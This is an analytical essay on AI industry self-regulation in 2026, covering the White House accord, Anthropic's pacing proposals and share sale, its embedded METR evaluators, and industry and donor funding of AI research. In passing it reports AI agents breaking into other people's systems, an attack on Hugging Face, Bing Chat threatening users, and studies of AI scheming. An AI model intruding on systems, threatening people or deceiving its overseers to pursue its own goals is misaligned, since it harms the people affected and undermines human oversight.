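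Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and said Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", Alberto reports. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The claim had some basis, since Amodei wanted to keep advanced chips from China and protect the American lead.

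In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for a law that would require companies to assess risks, have their models tested and audited, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to prevent AI from completely taking over its own development, and to control the pace of frontier AI development more generally. Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He wanted states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he did not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

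These last positions are stronger evidence of his sincerity than the September essay, because they would expose Anthropic to fifty state legislatures and to the courts. They also set him apart from OpenAI and the network Greg Brockman helped fund, both of which preferred national rules to state ones. Still, as with SB 1047, Anthropic's conduct once legislators start amending an actual bill will be better evidence than the essay.

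### What the White House accord binds anyone to do

On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Amodei for Anthropic, Musk for xAI and Brockman for OpenAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the document is one page long and that Trump called the approach "self-policing".

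Each company agreed to monitor what its models can do and whether they break into other systems. An internal team would check that this monitoring works, an independent outside auditor or evaluator would assess it, and a committee of independent directors would receive the reports. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes much of the accord's text, in which the signers acknowledge that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

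The accord is not a law, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it neither creates a common government-appointed auditor nor specifies how to test models. A company can therefore choose its auditor and negotiate what the auditor examines. The signers said nothing about slowing down, so the accord keeps only a weaker form of the first of Amodei's three steps. The signers gave up some money and privacy, and in return Trump publicly endorsed letting companies police themselves, at a time when the intrusions had strengthened the case for binding rules. Zuckerberg wrote that the accord should give people more confidence that the technology would work as intended, although none of the new audits had yet taken place.

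On 3 December the companies met members of Trump's AI task force and set deadlines, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December 2026 they were to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for monitoring their models. By 31 January 2027 they were to have minimum standards for internal controls, and they would "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance. The deadlines make inaction easier to notice, but the White House announced no penalty for missing them.

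In the statement about the December meeting, officials and companies also repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography, the mathematics that protects passwords and payments. The assessment may be correct, but readers had to trust an administration that wanted AI to advance and companies that had an interest in avoiding alarm.

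On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed. The White House said the new term captured the technology's promise and rapidly advancing capabilities. Nick Bostrom had used the word for a machine far beyond human ability, but under the order officials may use it for a chatbot on a government website. The change helps companies that want their current products to sound like the ones investors hope for. It also makes warnings about superintelligence in Bostrom's sense harder to understand, because the word now covers tools that millions of people use safely every day. No evidence shows that any company asked for the order, which also appealed politically to Trump because he likes large claims.

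### Alarm, advantage or the sale of shares

Amodei's calls for caution coincided with Anthropic's preparations to sell shares to the public. On 1 June the company filed a confidential draft prospectus. Three days later it published *When AI Builds Itself*, arguing that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* contrasts this document with the draft prospectus, which depends on AI development continuing. *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026) reports that investors had just valued the company at $965 billion. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October, six weeks after Amodei's essay, and in November it offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, to raise up to $64.35 billion.

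Some readers therefore took the September essay for marketing ahead of the share sale. The prospectus can be used to test this idea because it was written for investors. If Anthropic meant talk of catastrophe to attract them, it would probably have featured it prominently there.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words of risk factors in the company's filing, against 15,600 in Meta's. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quoted its warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But US law requires companies to tell investors what might go wrong, and a company that leaves out a danger it has discussed in public invites lawsuits. The section's length is also weak evidence of concern about AI's dangers, since much of it covered chips, staff and customers.

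Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing closely and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. He found that it mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated controlling AI mostly as a routine problem, and made Anthropic sound as much like a normal company as possible. Both descriptions can be right, because the warnings are extreme compared with those of other companies but mild compared with Amodei's essays. Anthropic spoke more calmly to investors than to the public, which counts against the theory that it raised the alarm to sell shares but does not look like complete candour either.

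The founders combined the two messages in a letter to prospective shareholders. They wrote that Anthropic existed largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers, and they presented the share sale as part of that effort, according to People Matters' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. By the fourth day of meetings with investors, orders had reached roughly six times the number of shares on offer. The warnings evidently did not deter buyers, but it is impossible to tell whether they attracted any, because Anthropic's sales had also grown enormously.

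Another explanation is that Anthropic wanted to protect its position. Alberto thought that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the frontier and that others would struggle to catch up. A slowdown that bound everyone would make catching up even harder. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which would appeal to a company that was ahead. But this theory is difficult to disprove, because a company that was behind could also use a slowdown to catch up, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models had fallen behind in practical quality during the summer. If Anthropic had a motive whether it was leading or trailing, that motive does not help explain why Amodei wrote when he did.

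According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's prospectus makes clear that the company would accept embedded evaluators on its own, but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did. He also reads the business plan as depending on AI that improves itself, and says Anthropic warned that rivals would beat it if it failed to build such AI. In September Amodei had written that companies must pursue such self-improvement "very carefully, if at all".

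The two positions are compatible if he thinks a race forces everyone to do something dangerous. The sums involved explain why Anthropic would not want to stop by itself. Its revenue rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter to $16.96 billion in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If that growth came entirely from better models, a two-week delay would have cost about 2/13 of the quarter's increase, or $830 million. Anthropic had also committed to spending $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing power and infrastructure, and it needs growing sales to pay for that.

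Sincere alarm remains the best explanation for how Amodei describes the danger. He has worked on AI's risks since 2016, before Anthropic existed, and he wrote after two months in which agents from his own company and its main rival had broken into other people's systems. His choice of remedies fits the company's interests more closely. Anthropic adopted the one measure it could easily take alone and made the more burdensome ones conditional on everyone else. It had also warned in its prospectus that employees who had joined for the safety mission might lose trust in management if they thought the company was falling short, so ignoring a letter from worried employees would have been a commercial risk too.

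### The evaluators inside Anthropic

On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun work. It compared the arrangement to banking, where supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools broadly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors.

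Anthropic created three levels of access for evaluators. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* explains that evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Evaluators at the middle level learn more and can publish without permission. Only METR had the highest level. Anthropic was also in early discussions with Hugging Face about becoming an evaluator. Hugging Face had recently experienced the consequences of tests going wrong.

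Anthropic wrote that evaluators should hold no shares in the companies they evaluate. That removes one conflict of interest, but a company can still influence a review through its choice of reviewer and the amount of work it expects from a small team. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of practice behind them. Bank examiners also work for the state, and a bank cannot dismiss them. In the same article, John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week.

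The publication terms seemed generous. METR could publish without Anthropic's approval, and Anthropic could ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR could tell readers what kind of information it had removed and whether it agreed with the removal.

Three weeks later METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared under much broader terms, which let Anthropic redact anything not already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep out confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence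 had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz, who had welcomed the promise of employee-like access, wrote that it had "not entirely survived contact with reality", partly because companies have trade secrets to protect.

Anthropic's reason is plausible. If it has found ways to make AI speed up AI research, publishing them would help its rivals and make the race faster, as Amodei says he fears. But the redactions covered the subject on which outsiders most needed evidence. Amodei's first of two reasons for slowing the whole industry was that AI had begun to accelerate its own development. Legislators who want to judge that claim must now rely on Anthropic, which has an interest in the answer, or on METR, which has seen the evidence but may not show most of it.

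Anthropic therefore still decides which evidence the public sees and who examines the rest, and it can still change its own rules. It has given up control over METR's conclusions and over whether readers learn that something is missing. This matters because the November report would otherwise have looked complete. The auditors due at six companies by the end of December may have less freedom. Under the accord they report to a committee of each company's board, and the commitments the executives signed do not require the findings to be published.

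## 2020 to 2026: who pays for research and independent judgement

Legislators who cannot judge a claim about AI themselves usually turn to academics, non-profit researchers and think tanks. But technology companies fund many of the academics, and a few donors, some of whom own shares in Anthropic, pay for much of the non-profit research on AI safety.

### Company money in universities

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, counted how many academics had taken money from the industry. They searched websites and CVs for ties between 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto and 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. One measure covered direct funding, such as a grant or award to the professor. A wider measure added funding for postgraduate study and any past job at one of the companies, including internships.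 Forty-nine of the professors counted as working on AI ethics because they had published at least one paper on the subject since 2015.

For many professors, there was too little information to tell whether they had ties. The last column below shows the lowest possible share with ties, which assumes that none of these professors had them, and the highest, which assumes that all of them did.

| Group and tie | Yes | No | Unknown | Share of known cases | Possible share of the whole group |
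|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All professors, direct funding | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29% to 73% |
| All professors, any tie | 125 | 23 | 119 | 84% | 47% to 91% |
| AI professors, direct funding | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36% to 74% |
| AI ethics professors, direct funding | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39% to 71% |
| AI ethics professors, any tie | 32 | 1 | 16 | 97% | 65% to 98% |

The 97% figure is probably too high, because professors with ties were easier to classify than those without. One award mentioned on a website was enough to establish a tie, but ruling out any tie required a detailed CV. Direct funding was no more common among ethics professors than among AI professors in general, so there is no sign here that companies singled out their potential critics. The four universities are rich and famous, and others may attract less company money.

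Ties were also common in journals and at conferences. Of 17 opinion pieces on the social effects of AI in *Nature* and *Science*, ten had at least one author with a past or present financial tie to these companies. From 2015 to 2019, all but one of the ethics workshops at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, had an organiser who worked or had recently worked for one of them. The exception, on financial services, featured the heads of AI at four big banks.

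*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences between 2018 and 2022, identifying funders from the acknowledgements. Companies funded about 10% of the papers, and public or non-profit bodies funded 51%. The median company-funded paper had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers that acknowledged no funding.

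The paper's other results are weaker than its title suggests. It reports that 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, against 4% and 2% in the other groups. These figures match each group's h-index (the largest number h such that h papers have at least h citations each) divided by its number of papers. Because an h-index grows more slowly than the number of papers, this calculation favours the smallest group, the company-funded one. The evidence for insularity is that company-funded papers cited each other about two percentage points more than other papers cited them, but both other groups favoured their own papers more strongly. The "recency bias" is a three-month difference between company-funded and unfunded papers in the average age of the work they cited.

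Gnewuch and Ruas also found a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations. That would explain about 1.8% of the variation in citations (0.133²), not the 13.3% they state. Companies may fund researchers who are already successful, and they publish tools that other people have to cite, such as Meta's PyTorch library. Papers by a company's own staff may count as unfunded, since employees often have no grant to acknowledge.

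### Choosing topics and biasing findings

Neither study compared the conclusions of company-funded researchers with those of others, so neither can distinguish a funder's influence on the choice of topics from bias in the findings. The tobacco industry tried to influence both. According to Abdalla and Abdalla, its research council spent most of its grants on work unrelated to the effects of smoking. Its lawyers rejected proposals that treated nicotine as addictive and looked for projects that blamed lung cancer on something else, such as keeping pet birds. Scientists could use the council's money to do honest, useful work on the basic biology of cancer, and the industry could still cite their papers in court as proof of its good intentions.

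Abdalla and Abdalla think technology companies have a similar effect on research topics, though they don't claim that the companies intend it. In their view, company money favours questions with technical answers, such as how to make an algorithm treat two groups equally, over the question of whether anyone should use the algorithm. This is plausible, but researchers have hardly measured it. Gnewuch and Ruas found that 77% of the citations in company-funded papers went to ten fields, compared with 75% and 72% for the other groups, a small difference.

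Medicine has much better evidence of biased findings, because researchers have run thousands of trials on similar questions with different sponsors. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a Cochrane review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), combined many such comparisons. Manufacturer-sponsored studies reported favourable results 27% more often than other studies, and favourable conclusions 34% more often. The industry's studies were no worse on standard measures of quality, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments, so a careful reader of a single paper would often have found nothing wrong with it.

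One explanation is that unfavourable results go unpublished. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared journal articles with the files of the US drug regulator. The regulator considered 38 of 74 trials positive, and companies had published 37 of those. Of the 36 other trials, 22 were unpublished and 11 were published in a way that made them look positive. Nobody can repeat this study for AI, because no regulator holds a list of every safety test that companies have started.

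### Google and Timnit Gebru

Companies have the most control over the researchers they employ. In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, wrote a paper with Emily Bender and others about the dangers of large language models, including their energy use, the prejudices they learn from training data and how easily people mistake their output for understanding. Google was building such models for its own products. That autumn, managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees from it.

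Gebru asked who had criticised the paper and why. She wrote that if Google did not meet her conditions, she would work out a date to leave. She also sent colleagues an email complaining about how Google treated women and minority staff, and advised them to stop writing documents about diversity, saying they changed nothing. In early December, Google ended her employment with immediate effect.

Google said it had accepted Gebru's resignation, and that her email to colleagues was not what it expected of a manager. Jeff Dean, its head of AI, told staff that the authors had submitted the paper one day before the deadline instead of the required two weeks. He also said it left out relevant research on making large models more efficient and less biased. Gebru said she had not resigned and that Google had fired her. Colleagues said Google had rarely enforced the two-week rule, and more than 2,000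 employees signed a protest.

Google may have had genuine scholarly objections, and an employer can reasonably decline to put its name on a paper it thinks is one-sided. But Google was judging criticism of its own products, and without its internal records, outsiders cannot tell whether it applied a neglected rule because of the paper's message. The attempt to limit the paper failed. The paper was published in March 2021 and became far better known than it would otherwise have been. Gebru later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute with money from charitable foundations.

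Leaked documents suggest that Gebru's paper was not the only one affected. Abdalla and Abdalla cite instructions telling Google's scientists to "strike a positive tone" and to consult policy and public relations staff before writing about certain topics. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an anonymous former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff there searched papers for anything unflattering, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to get approved. That account covers only one company, but this kind of review would produce the pattern seen in medicine even if every published paper were accurate.

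### Affiliations missing from policy articles

Readers can allow for a conflict of interest only if they know about it. In 2024, 17 researchers argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that far-reaching policies should require strong evidence of the risks they address. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, found that five of the 17 had company positions that the article did not mention. One was Meta's vice president of AI research. The others had co-founded companies such as Databricks, Together.ai and World Labs. In October 2024 the 17 researchers added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, without saying which.

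The five included Ion Stoica and Fei-Fei Li, who had both argued against California's SB 1047. News reports often introduced Li only as a Stanford professor, but she had also co-founded World Labs, a business that AI rules might affect.

People in the field knew about most of these positions, but a legislative aide might not have. Casper and colleagues do not show that the five changed the argument of the article, which 12 other people also signed. They also compare calls for more evidence on AI with similar statements from defenders of tobacco and fossil fuels. The resemblance is uncomfortable, but people ask for more evidence when the evidence really is limited as well as when they want to delay.

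Casper and colleagues' main argument does not depend on anyone's motives. Companies hold much of the evidence about their own systems. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Legislators who wait for evidence before they act may be waiting for something only companies can supply. The researchers therefore want the first laws to make companies document and disclose more about their systems.

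### A few donors behind safety research

Research on catastrophic risk depends less on grants from technology companies than academic computer science does, but it relies on few donors. The largest is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. According to Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient, the foundation gave more than $205 million for work on "navigating transformative AI" between January 2024 and late 2025. Nobody has a reliable figure for its share of all safety funding, partly because companies do not publish what they spend on their own safety teams.

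Donors with ties to effective altruism also pay for many of the programmes that train new researchers. A young researcher may therefore rely on the same few donors for a course, a first grant and a job. If one of them loses interest in a subject, few others can replace the money.

Defenders of these donations usually argue that nobody else would have paid for the research. US federal agencies have shown little interest in research on controlling AI, and effective altruists funded it for years while most academics dismissed it. Without their money, more of this work would have taken place inside AI companies or not at all. This is a strong argument for the donations, but the lack of other funders also makes it risky for recipients to offend their donors.

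Coefficient's staff answer the charge of bias by saying that people they fund often criticise AI companies in public. Transformer, a grantee, also criticised Coefficient's own circle in an article on insularity. But donors' preferences affect what gets funded. Moskovitz and Tuna's charity told Coefficient it did not want to pay for some kinds of right-leaning AI policy advocacy, so Coefficient's staff had to look for other donors for it.

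### When the donor owns shares

Anthropic's success will bring in much larger sums. In 2025 it let staff with at least two years at the company each sell up to a fifth of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. In February 2026 it let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares in total, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* In November it went public and reached a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

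All seven of Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth from the company. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* values that pledge at $112 billion at the IPO price. Coefficient has given away $7 billion to date, a sixteenth of that amount, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Semafor also describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it to handle much of the new money. Only some of the money will go to AI safety, since these donors also care about global health and animal welfare. It may also arrive slowly. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told KSL that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", and many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

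A donor whose wealth is in Anthropic shares loses money if a grantee persuades legislators to restrict the company. Promising the money to charity does not remove this conflict. Suppose a donor has pledged 80% of a $1 billion shareholding, and a new law would cut the share price by 5%. The donor would lose $50 million, of which $40 million would have gone to good causes. Even a donor who does not care about personal wealth could see the law as a loss to the world's poor.

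Such donors could change a field without instructing anyone. For example, 100 research groups of equal quality might be split evenly between those that broadly accept Anthropic's strategy and those that want binding limits on it. Each year, donors might renew the grants of 90% of the first 50 and 80% of the others, because they find the work of people who share their outlook slightly more convincing. After five years, about 30 of the friendly groups and 16 of the critical ones would remain. The critics' share would have fallen from half to about 36%, without any donor punishing anyone or any researcher changing their mind. Some of the remaining critics may also soften their criticism if they notice which groups are losing their grants.

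The numbers are invented, and the real donors may not behave like this. Anthropic's employees disagree with each other, and some may deliberately fund the company's critics. Many worried about AI before they owned any shares, so their choice of causes may reflect long-held beliefs. Those who sell their shares will also have less reason to protect the company. A fair test would need several years of grants after employees can sell freely to see whether groups that call for binding limits on Anthropic lose funding relative to similar groups.

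Anthropic's own fund is more concerning. The company has committed 5% of its shares to the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which would be worth about $75 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, according to *From Carnegie to Claude* in The New Indian Express. Unlike a charitable foundation, it does not have to pay out a minimum share of its assets each year or file public tax returns. Anthropic says it will report on the fund's activities and will not use its shares for lobbying or political donations. Even so, a company that regulators and researchers are supposed to watch will decide who receives money from one of the largest charitable funds in the world.

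The OpenAI Foundation raises a similar problem, because its wealth also rises and falls with the value of one AI company. It held 26% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion when the company restructured in 2025.

### Whether safety groups soften their message

Gabriel Alfour, who devised the strategy of the campaign group ControlAI, argues in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* (2026) that most of the community's policy organisations avoid telling politicians directly about extinction or the laws needed to prevent it, because they want to look respectable. He attributes this not to a conspiracy but to people who worry about AI finding sensible reasons to do something more comfortable. An investor can put money into Anthropic, an engineer can join a company's safety team, and a policy expert can work at a think tank that rarely mentions extinction. In his view, these choices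 are all defensible, and none of them upsets friends who work at AI companies.

His evidence is that plain speech worked for ControlAI. The group briefed more than 150 UK lawmakers in just over a year, and 112 of them supported its campaign. Experts had told him that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction and superintelligence.

A reader of Alfour's post counted only 35 members of the House of Commons among the 112 politicians. The others sat in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures. The reader looked up five of the 35, and only one seemed to have spoken publicly about superintelligence. At around the same time, 33 members had signed a motion about the dangers of chatbots, so signing a statement of concern about AI may not mean much. Alfour answered that he wanted to show that the experts were wrong about what politicians would tolerate.

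Alfour seems to be right on that narrow point. The statement mentioned extinction and called for binding regulation, and 112 politicians signed it. This doesn't show that they would vote for a law that costs companies money, or that ControlAI achieves more than the organisations Alfour criticises. He also competes with those organisations for donations. People who think catastrophe is possible but unlikely should sound calmer than people who expect it, and Alfour gives little evidence that the organisations' caution comes from ties to AI companies rather than honest uncertainty.

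ControlAI's history supports part of his argument. Alfour writes that the group began with short campaigns, including one on deepfakes, to get its funding started, and turned fully to superintelligence only after raising money for it. Oliver Habryka called the deepfake campaign misleading and suspected that ControlAI's real aim was to slow AI down. Alfour denied that it was misleading.

*A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* argues that supporters of SB 1047 were wrong to conclude from its defeat that they should have watered it down further. Politicians such as J.D. Vance thought that AI regulation would protect established companies, which the essay takes as a sign that they had not heard the message about extinction. They may equally have heard it and rejected it. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* says that many safety organisations censor themselves, and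 estimates that the field has about 3.6 researchers for every advocate in the United States. That ratio does not show why people chose research.

### The charge of insularity

Critics outside the safety community think it has too much influence. *The siren song of AI safety*, published by Tech Policy Press after governments announced several AI safety bodies in late 2023, cites researchers who see "AI safety" as a well-funded, well-connected community with its own interests.

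Transformer reports the criticism that AI safety research is insular in more detail. Many safety researchers live in London or around San Francisco, where their friends and partners often work for an AI company or a funder. They publish much of their work on their own websites and forums instead of in academic journals. Academics who study language complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, keep rediscovering known methods. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety called the enthusiasm for the field misguided and blamed Anthropic's leaders and sympathetic grant-makers.

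Another group of researchers compared studies of scheming, in which an AI deceives people to pursue its own goals, with attempts 50 years earlier to teach apes language. They argued that in both cases, a small circle of people who expected a result could read too much into ambiguous behaviour.

Safety researchers have good answers to some of these criticisms. Peer review in computer science is slow and often careless, and machine learning researchers of all kinds now publish without waiting for it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, said that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. Working with people they already know is also quicker. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 made rogue behaviour harder to dismiss as a misreading of experiments, but it did not prove that every earlier experiment was sound.

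Speed does not explain everything. In a 2023 post, the AI professor David Krueger listed reasons safety researchers gave him for not publishing in academic venues. One was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. People who think that way will miss objections from outside, and more varied funding would not by itself change their minds.

### Disclosure

The simplest remedy is to make authors and advisers declare their interests, but this can make their advice more biased. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked participants to estimate the value of coins in a jar that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had examined the jar closely gave them suggestions. Advisers who earned more if the participant's estimate was accurate suggested about $16 on average. Those who earned more if the estimate was high suggested about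 $20 when the conflict was secret and about $24 when it was disclosed.

Once warned, participants discounted the advice, but not by enough to make up for the extra exaggeration. Advisers may have felt free to exaggerate after giving a warning, or they may have been trying to offset the discount they expected. The participants were students playing for small sums, so the size of the effect may not carry over to scientists with reputations to protect.

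Disclosure works better when people can avoid the conflict of interest. Sah and Loewenstein (2014) found in *Nothing to Declare* that advisers who could turn down a conflict were more likely to do so if they would have to disclose it. Readers can also overreact to disclosures. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures*, Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues (2012) showed doctors summaries of invented drug trials. The doctors trusted industry-funded trials less, even when the methods were rigorous.

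The 2024 policy article should have listed the five missing affiliations, since readers had a right to know them and including them would have been easy. But disclosure would not necessarily have made the argument more balanced. Abdalla and Abdalla prefer cutting or severely limiting the financial ties themselves, as some medical ethicists recommend.

### Pooled and public money

A pooled fund combines money from many donors, and someone other than the donors chooses the recipients. The Health Effects Institute in Boston, which studies air pollution, is an encouraging example. The US government and the car industry have each paid about half of its core budget since 1980, and neither controls its research. When industry groups disputed studies that linked fine particles to early death, the institute had independent scientists reanalyse the data, and in 2000 they confirmed the link. But this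 is only one successful case, and air pollution is easier to measure than the risk of losing control of AI.

Donors with Anthropic shares could do something similar by selling them early and giving the proceeds to a fund whose managers have no stake in any AI company. That would remove the financial conflict, though not the shared friends and beliefs. Public money has limits too. Toronto's Vector Institute, an AI research centre, gets most of its budget from governments and about a third from industry. Abdalla and Abdalla complain that it has still said little about the ethical problems its sponsors cause, but they grant that the funding may not be the reason. A government that wants to win an AI race might also prefer not to fund research that could produce unwelcome findings about AI.

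### Evaluators the company did not choose

The best experimental evidence for any of these remedies comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the law required factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 factories. Under the usual system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For the other group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that had broken the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

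The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much random assignment would achieve alone. Evaluating AI also takes rarer skills than measuring smoke, and there is no agreed legal limit to check the results against. Still, the usual system in Gujarat closely resembles the arrangements AI companies made in 2026. Anthropic picked METR to work inside the company, and under the White House accord each signatory could hire its own auditor. A public body could assign the evaluators and pay them from a levy on developers, even if only a few organisations were qualified.

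### Protecting people who speak out

Employees often know things that no outside evaluator will find. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Of the employees named as whistleblowers, 82% said they had been fired, forced out or given different duties. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the government pays large rewards for reporting fraud against it, but only 14% in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in other ways too, but the gap suggests that people respond to rewards as well as to protection.

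California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks or breaches of the law. It would probably not have helped Gebru, because her disagreement with her managers was about a research paper. Protecting researchers like her would require contracts that let them publish after a fixed period, with exceptions for trade secrets and dangerous details.

### Moving between companies and government

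The last remedy is to make officials wait before they join a company they have regulated, or to keep new officials away from decisions about a former employer. The evidence on this is mixed. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost about 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. Clients had evidently been paying for the connection as well as expertise. But *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) found that lawyers at the American financial regulator who later joined private firms had mostly enforced the rules more aggressively, perhaps to show employers how good they were.

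Strict limits would also shrink an already small pool of experts. In late 2025 Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI and was married to a senior adviser at Coefficient, was head of safety at the US government's centre for AI standards. A rule against such ties would have excluded one of the people best able to judge the companies' claims. A narrower rule could have let him assess AI systems in general but kept him out of decisions about OpenAI or any organisation that Coefficient funds. The Coefficient exclusion would cover much of the non-profit safety field.
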